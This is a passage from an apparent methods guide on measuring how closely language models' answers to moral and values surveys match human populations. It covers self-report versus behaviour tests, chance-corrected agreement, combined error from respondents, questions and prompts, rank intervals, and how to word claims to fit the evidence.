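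Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched survey statements to tests of behavior more carefully. They turned 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and handling emotions into 2,262 requests for advice, and three people checked that each request tested its statement. In one request, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings. All 25 models reported low impulsiveness, but in situations where people were divided, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-reports often did not predict which models would show more of a given trait in their advice. But when all the models report similar scores, their order on the questionnaire may be largely noise.

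Models' survey answers seem to match their behavior poorly even when the questions are written for chatbots. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Models' answers to these items correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings of their open-ended replies, although human and AI raters agreed reasonably well about those replies (0.51).

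Together, these results are a good reason not to infer a model's conduct from a values or personality questionnaire. They are less relevant when a user asks directly about divorce or euthanasia, because the survey item and the user's request then raise the same issue. Röttger and colleagues came closest to testing this case, using models from 2023.

### A practical check

A researcher can run this test on a subset of the survey, such as 25 random items from each main topic. For each item, they write roughly four realistic requests that raise the same issue without quoting the question. For divorce, one user might ask what to tell a sister whose marriage is unhappy but not abusive, and another might want help with a letter to a son who is leaving his wife. Half the users should lean toward one side and half toward the other, in case the model tends to agree with whoever is asking. Real messages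 are a useful source of requests. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, collected 104 from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. People who don't know the model's survey answers should confirm that each request raises the intended issue.

The model then answers each request several times in fresh chats, with no answer options and no instruction to take sides. If it usually declines to take a position, the researcher can add a second round in which the user presses for a recommendation, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did from the start. The researcher should report the two rounds separately, because many users will see only the first kind of reply.

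At least two people should code the replies in random order, without knowing which model wrote them or what it chose in the survey. They should use the survey's own answer scale, plus a code for replies that take no position. Coding a reply's position on the issue is safer than coding the value behind it. When Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write replies expressing particular values, only 11% succeeded. An AI coder can handle a larger set once the researcher has checked its codes against human ones, but it shouldn't replace people entirely. On one of Contreras's five traits, models' self-reports agreed better with AI raters (0.53) than with human raters (0.18), so AI coding could make a survey look more valid than it is.

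Suppose the model takes the permissive side on 20 of 25 items in multiple choice and on 19 in its open replies, and the two match on 20 items. That is 80% agreement, but two unrelated sets of answers this permissive would match about 66% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

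Agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.42, which is moderate. With only 25 items, the true uncorrected agreement could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. The researcher should report these figures along with the average shift toward stricter or more permissive answers, the rank correlation across items and the share of replies that take no position. If the study covers several models, the report should also show whether they rank in the same order on the survey and in open answers. Repeating the multiple-choice questions in a second wording provides a baseline, since open answers are unlikely to match the survey answers more closely than answers to the two wordings match each other.

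Researchers making a claim about a population should have some of its members answer the same requests as the model. Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people choose an action in each scenario, which is enough to find a strong consensus but leaves a margin of error of about 31 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. A hundred people per request would reduce that to about 10 points, if they were a sound sample of that population.

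## Combining the uncertainties and wording the claim

Every step of a comparison adds error. The human sample is imperfect, the researcher could have chosen other questions, and the model's answers depend on the prompt. An interval that allows for only one of these makes the result look more certain than it is.

### A ledger of errors

Survey researchers use the total survey error framework, which they began developing in the 1940s, to track such problems. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* explains that the framework divides error into representation (who answered) and measurement (what their answers reveal). *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the framework to data from online platforms, lists four kinds of representation error in surveys: coverage, sampling, nonresponse and adjustment (errors from weighting).

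The framework also separates variance from bias. If a pollster could repeat the same survey 1,000 times, the variance would be how much the results differed from one another, and the bias would be the gap between their average and the true value.

In 2026 Sen, Ahnert and colleagues adapted the framework to answers generated by language models and called the result total simulated survey error (TS2E). According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), TS2E assigns error to the stages of designing a simulation. Its case study simulated vote choice in the 2024 American National Election Studies. Including attitudes, such as party identification and ideology, in the profiles given to the model had the strongest and most consistent effect of the design choices.

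TS2E is about simulated respondents, but the same bookkeeping works for any comparison between a model and a population:

| | Human answers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Regions left out, people who refused, weights that ignore education | One version, prompt or language standing in for the model; refused questions |
| Measurement | Translation, differences in how people use the scale | Option order, a tendency to agree, mistakes in coding open replies |

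The choice of questions affects both columns and needs its own entry. The researcher enters a standard error for random errors and the likely direction and size, or "unknown", for systematic ones. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* similarly puts coverage, nonresponse, skipped questions and measurement error in ordinary surveys on a common scale so that readers can see which matters most.

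It makes sense to list random and systematic errors separately because more data reduce only the random ones. Suchecki and Florès gave two models the profiles of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey. About 33% of the respondents had said they were "quite interested" in politics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that answer for 80% of the profiles and GPT-5-mini for 89%. With 14,000 answers, the random error in these figures is less than one percentage point, yet both models' figures are more than 45 points too high.

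Human surveys have the same problem. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) reports that in election polls from 1998 to 2014, the total error was about twice what the published margins implied. Doubling the margin doesn't always fix this, though, as the large vaccination surveys showed.

### Resampling respondents, questions and prompts together

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. For a comparison between a model and two groups, it has five steps:

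1. Draw respondents at random with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all. Keep each person's answers together and recalculate the weights. If the pollster sampled villages, draw whole villages.
2. Draw questions in the same way. If several questions cover one topic, draw whole topics.
3. Draw prompts in the same way.
4. Recalculate the result, such as the model's distance from non-graduates minus its distance from graduates.
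5. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Each bootstrap round should use the same questions and prompts for both groups, because an unusual question often moves the model away from both, and that part of the error cancels out in the difference. With only five prompts, the bootstrap typically understates their contribution to the standard error by about a tenth, so ten or more would be better.

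Some studies already do the first step. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions and resampled the survey's respondents to carry its sampling uncertainty into the results.

Another approach is to estimate each source of error separately and add them up. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats questions and prompt wordings as random draws from larger pools, but the model and temperature as fixed, because researchers usually choose those deliberately. If the sources are independent, their variances add, and the same rule can cover respondents:

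combined standard error = √(respondents² + questions² + prompts²)

In Messing's tests on AI safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding questions made the usual confidence intervals less trustworthy, because the intervals narrowed while the error from the choice of prompt and AI grader stayed the same.

The largest source of error depends on the task. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing found that the questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty and prompt wording for less than 3%. Prompts probably matter more on value surveys, where Rupprecht and colleagues found that all nine of their models were sensitive to paraphrasing. A small pilot study can show whether to add more questions or more prompts.

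Extra runs of the model can't substitute for either. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used GPT-3.5's simulated answers to estimate 33 average ratings from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real ones contained the true average in only 3% of cases. Using a newer model wouldn't remove the underlying problem. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations* that too many simulated answers make the intervals too narrow, and they propose a way to choose a suitable number.

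### Why the questions count as a sample

A claim about divorce needs only questions about divorce, but in a claim about "moral views" in general, a study's 50 questions stand in for many others the researcher could have asked. A different 50 would have given a somewhat different result, and the interval should include that variation.

Ignoring this is an example of what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes it as treating things that vary by chance, such as the items in an experiment, as if they were fixed.

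Nobody draws moral questions at random from a complete list, so resampling them shows only how much the result varies among questions like those in the study. It doesn't account for topics the survey left out.

### A gap that disappears

Suppose a researcher asks Model X 50 moral questions using ten prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scores 0.02 closer to graduates than to non-graduates. This gap has a standard error of 0.003 from respondents, 0.012 from questions and 0.010 from prompts. If the three are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.003² + 0.012² + 0.010²), or about 0.016.

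| Sources of error included | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 0.003 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Respondents and questions | 0.012 | −0.004 to 0.044 |
| Respondents, questions and prompts | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.051 |

The interval from respondents alone is well above zero, which supports the finding that, averaged over these 50 questions and ten prompts, the model is closer to graduates. The full interval includes zero, so we can't tell from this study whether the model's moral answers in general are closer to graduates'. The full interval also doesn't show that the model is equally close to both groups, since the gap could be as large as 0.05.

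The result is so uncertain because the gap varies widely from question to question. A standard error of 0.012 with 50 questions means the gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.085, more than four times the average gap. If they follow a bell curve, the model is closer to non-graduates on about four questions in ten.

Interviewing four times as many people would barely change the combined standard error, but asking four times as many questions under four times as many prompts would cut it to about 0.008. If the gap were still 0.02, the interval would run from about 0.004 to 0.036, and the general claim would have some support.

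### The closest of 60 groups

Naming the closest group is riskier than comparing two groups chosen in advance. OpinionQA, for example, has 60 groups. Suppose all 60 are really equally far from a model, and each measured distance has an independent standard error of 0.01. The group that ranks closest will look, on average, about 0.023 closer than the typical group by chance. If five of the groups are small and have standard errors of 0.03, one of those five will usually rank closest, and another will usually rank farthest.

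The groups also overlap. A well-paid liberal graduate, for example, counts toward the results for high earners, liberals and graduates. If graduates rank first and high earners second, the ranking can't show whether education or income matters more. The overlap makes the groups' errors correlated, which is another reason to resample individual people instead of treating each group as a separate survey.

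Small changes in the data can change which model or group ranks first. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model, according to a study that Messing cites. Similarly, if graduates are closest to the model in a moral survey's full data but come first in only 35% of resamples, with liberals first in 30% and high earners in 15%, the data don't establish that graduates are the closest group.

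Researchers should therefore report a rank interval, meaning the range of ranks a group could plausibly have. Statisticians developed such intervals to compare hospitals and schools. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2017) derives them from a test of the difference between every pair of institutions, and applies the method to 64 Dutch hospitals.

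With 60 groups there are 1,770 pairs, so the threshold for calling a difference clear has to be much stricter than for a single comparison. The standard error of each difference should come from the joint resampling, which accounts for the overlap between groups. Suppose 45 groups are clearly farther from the model than graduates are, and none is clearly closer. Graduates then rank somewhere from 1st to 15th.

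These intervals can be wide. *csranks* (2024), a paper on software for calculating them, applies them to the 2018 results of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom's true rank in mathematics could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd among the countries compared. That interval is for a single country picked in advance. A researcher who looks at the whole ranking and then names the winner needs simultaneous intervals, which are designed to hold for all the groups at once.

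### Auditing a headline

In a hypothetical paper, researchers claim that "Model X shares the moral views of the average human". They asked 2,000 volunteers on an English-language website to rate how wrong 40 acts are, from 0 to 10. They then had the model rate the same acts and found a correlation of 0.90 between its ratings and the volunteers' averages.

| Step | What the study did | Effect on the headline |
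|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Collected default answers without defining "shares" | Say "gave ratings", not "shares views" |
| Check the sample | Used volunteers, 80% of them American or British | Replace "human" with "volunteers" |
| Weight the answers | Used no weights, although 80% were graduates | Mention the graduates |
| Choose questions | Picked acts that nearly everyone condemns or accepts | Replace "moral views" with "40 acts" |
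| Elicit answers | Ran one version once, with one English prompt | Name the version and the prompt |
| Measure the distance | Reported only a correlation | Claim a similar order, not similar ratings |
| Check disagreement | Compared only averages | Claim nothing about the range of views |
| Test for a lean | Compared no groups | Claim nothing about who is closest |
| Check use | Collected no open replies | Claim nothing about advice |
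| Combine uncertainties | Reported no interval | Add one, and say what it leaves out |

Treating the 40 acts as a sample gives a 95% interval for the correlation of about 0.82 to 0.95. It can't include the effect of prompts, because the authors tried only one. The strongest sentence the evidence allows is something like this:

> Under one English prompt, Model X (version 3.1) ranked 40 acts by wrongness in much the same order as 2,000 online volunteers did on average. Most of the volunteers were American or British graduates. The correlation was 0.90 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.95), but the interval does not allow for changes in the prompt.

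The paper should follow this sentence with a baseline, such as the correlation for a program that only tells harmful acts from harmless ones.

Some of the missing claims would be easy to add. Running nine more prompts would take an afternoon, and the existing data are enough to report how far the model's ratings are from the volunteers' averages. Saying "adults" instead of "volunteers", even for one country, would require a new human sample. Saying "humans" would require good samples from most of the world and a decision about whether to count people or countries equally.

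### Matching the wording to the evidence

Broad claims need evidence from many settings, which is scarce. *More Parameters Than Populations* (Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on language models in survey research and found that few tested models systematically across several populations, languages or topics. The wordings below use Germany as an example and assume that the result holds across several prompts.

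| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| Opt-in sample | "Close to the volunteers in this study" |
| Good probability sample, properly weighted | "Close to German adults in 2025, on these questions" |
| High correlation across questions | "Ranks these acts in a similar order to Germans" |
| Small distance, judged against human yardsticks | "About as close to Germans as Austrians are" |
| Matching response distributions, overall and within groups | "Reproduces how German opinion is divided on these questions" |
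| Accurate steered answers | "Gives similar answers to Germans when told to answer as a German" |
| Accurate predicted answers | "Estimates Germans' answers to within 5 points on average" |
| Gap whose interval includes zero | "We could not tell which group is closer" |
| Several groups that could rank first | "Graduates and liberals were among the closest groups" |
| Open replies that match people's replies to the same requests | "Takes similar positions to Germans when giving advice on these issues" |

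A claim about moral views in general also needs a wide range of topics and an interval that treats the questions as a sample.

Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) wrote *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* as guidance for the American Association for Public Opinion Research. They say that researchers shouldn't call simulated respondents "participants" or describe AI-generated data as a "poll" or "survey", and that synthetic responses can't have a margin of error. They also advise against reporting the number of AI instances, because the instances aren't independent and the count is a poor guide to data quality. The number of runs should be listed with settings such as temperature, rather than where readers expect a sample size.

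The interval in the graduate example fits this guidance because it describes a comparison with real respondents. It should still come with a list of the errors it includes, so that readers don't mistake it for an ordinary polling margin.

A report of a comparison should include:

- the target population, the survey's dates, how it recruited people, how many answered and which weights the researcher used
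- the questions, how the researcher chose them and which ones they dropped
- whether the answers are default, steered or predicted
- the exact model version, dates, language, prompts, option orders, temperature, number of runs and refusals
- the distance, next to human yardsticks and simple baselines
- an interval for the main result, the sources of error it covers and any known biases it leaves out
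- a rank interval for any group described as closest
- results within the population and for open replies, or a statement that the study didn't test them
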